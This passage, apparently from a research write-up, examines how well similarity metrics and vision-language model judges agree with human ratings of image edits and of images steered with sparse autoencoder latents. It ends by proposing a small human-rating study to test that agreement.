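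Spatial relations cause a similar problem. For the instruction "add an apple to the right of the banana", a picture with the apple on the left still contains both objects. BPM checks positions with explicit rules because a similarity score alone may miss the mistake. Its position rule agreed with people in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the editing system, and its size rule in 89% to 93%. Position doesn't matter for most colours and textures, but it would for "striped sleeves" or "a dress with a red collar".

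Text similarity may also miss damage, since a dress with a melted hem can still match "red dress" very well. Kadambi, Garrepalli and colleagues (2025), in *MADI*, describe text similarity as less sensitive to structural faults and to whether a picture looks real. They did not test this, but it fits the low correlation with visual quality in MedEBench.

Conversely, a score can rise when people see no change. A slight shift in sheen or contrast might move SigLIP 2's embedding towards the phrase without making the dress look redder. Choosing the highest-scoring of several images makes this more likely. Suppose the score and people's ratings are normally distributed with a correlation of r across ten independent versions of a picture. The highest-scoring version is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean score, but only 1.54r standard deviations above the mean rating. With r = 0.3,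 its rating would be only 0.46 standard deviations above the mean on average.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes the instruction and both pictures as input and answers a question about them, so it should avoid some of these mistakes. How well its answers agree with people's judgments depends heavily on the question. In MedEBench, GPT-4o's rating of the requested change correlated at 0.79 with the experts' ranking, far higher than any similarity score.

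However, the judge had help from the real "after" image and a description of the expected change, which GPT-4o had written from the real pair of images. When it received only the editing prompt instead of the description, the correlation fell to 0.64. A steered picture has no real "after" image, so a judge would have to work from the target phrase. We could make the task easier with a specific question, such as "Is the dress red, and is it still the same dress?"

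GPT-4o was much worse at judging preservation. Its preservation ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with the experts' preservation ranking but 0.76 with their visual quality ranking, so it seems to have given attractive images high preservation ratings. Masked SSIM, a formula from 2004, had a correlation of 0.82 with the experts' preservation ranking. For steering, it would therefore make sense to use a vision-language model to check whether the dress is red and to compare the images directly to check the background.

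In the three-image test by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o did not rank the good edit first in 22% of cases, although the alternatives were a noisy copy of the source and an unrelated new picture. Gao and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.22 between GPT-4's and people's ratings of how well edits followed the instruction. That figure may not be reliable. Kendall's correlation, another measure of rank agreement, is usually about two thirds of Spearman's elsewhere in the table, but it is higher than Spearman's in three of four places in the row containing this figure.

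These models are also old, and newer ones may be better judges. Training a judge on human ratings can improve it. EditProbe, which Gao and colleagues trained on ratings from their own benchmark, reached correlations of 0.80 for following the instruction and 0.77 for preservation. Images damaged by steering may look different from the edits it was trained on, so it would need to be tested on them before anyone relied on it for latents.

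### Ranking systems and judging single pictures

Some benchmarks justify their choice of judge by showing that it ranks editing systems much as the public does. *CPI-Bench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores edits with a vision-language model and compares the resulting ranking of systems with the Arena leaderboard, which is based on people's votes. Its ranking matched the leaderboard more closely than those of the other benchmarks examined.

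But a judge can rank systems well and still be unreliable on single images. Suppose one system is better on every image, and the judge recognises this only 60% of the time. Over 500 images, the judge will almost certainly pick the better system, because the random errors cancel out. Over ten images, it will pick the better system only 63% of the time and score a tie another 20% of the time.

*D-Scope* has 1,000 cases but only ten prompts per concept. A score that agrees only weakly with people's judgments may therefore be good enough to compare two retrieval rules across the whole benchmark, but not to show which of two latents better produces "red dress". If SigLIP 2 scores shiny cloth higher than people would, averaging over all 1,000 cases won't remove that bias.

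Scores can also be harder to compare across different instructions. When Li and colleagues correlated scores with human ratings over all the edits by one system, the average correlation was only 0.27 for LPIPS, 0.06 for CLIP's text similarity and 0.44 for GPT-4o. They argue that comparing edits across instructions makes little sense, because people can't easily say whether a changed tie is better than a changed television. By the same reasoning, a target gain of 0.03 may represent a very different visible change for "red dress" than for "wooden table".

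### Are there human ratings for steered latents?

No one seems to have published human ratings of target gain or preservation for images steered with a single SAE latent. Xu and colleagues score the images in their steering benchmark with SigLIP 2 and LPIPS. The human labels in *D-Scope* are from its nudity detection experiment and record what the images showed, not the quality of any edits.

The closest evidence comes from the small study by Cassano and colleagues, in which people looked for damage in images from which SAE latents had removed an object. With SAEmnesia, the share of steered images in which people found damage was nearly twice the share the vision-language model found in the main experiment, although people and the model may have judged different samples. With the method that replaces patches instead of steering, people found damage slightly less often than the model did.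 Both found less damage with patch replacement than with SAEmnesia, but the difference was much larger in people's judgments.

Some results from ordinary editing should also apply to latents. LPIPS and text similarity are computed the same way however the image was made, so a high similarity to "red dress" is no better evidence of a visible change when the edit came from a latent. The advice to ask separately about what changed and what was preserved also applies.

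The exact agreement rates probably don't carry over. There are reasons to expect a better match between scores and people for steering:

- Much of the *D-Scope* benchmark consists of colours, materials and textures. The local edits that Li and colleagues studied also included adding and removing objects and changing actions, which may be harder for an image-text encoder to judge.
- SigLIP 2 may judge attributes more accurately than the CLIP model in their test.
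- The steered images in *D-Scope* contain no reconstruction errors to confuse the preservation score.

There are also reasons to expect worse agreement. Editing systems often produce very different pictures from the same instruction, whereas two latents for "red", or two neighbouring strengths of one latent, may produce nearly identical ones. Close pairs are harder for people to rank, and a small error in the score can reverse their order. Steering can also push the generator into unusual internal states, which may cause kinds of damage that are rare in ordinary edits. Xu and colleagues report the strength with the highest SigLIP 2 score, so the pictures they select are more likely to have scores that are too high.

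A fairly small study could settle this. It would use 400 pairs of edited images, with each pair made from one source image using two different latents. One group of people would see only the dresses and say which is redder. Another group would see the source and both edited images with the dress hidden, and say which background is closer to the source. With three people per pair, each question would need 1,200 answers, enough to measure the agreement to within about five percentage points. At the rate Zimmermann and colleagues estimated for their tests of GoogLeNet, the answers to both questions would cost about $300.

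Some of the pairs should include an unsteered image or one steered with a random latent. If steering with a random latent produces a clearly positive target gain, but people see no more red than in the unsteered image, we would know how much of the published gain is invisible to them.
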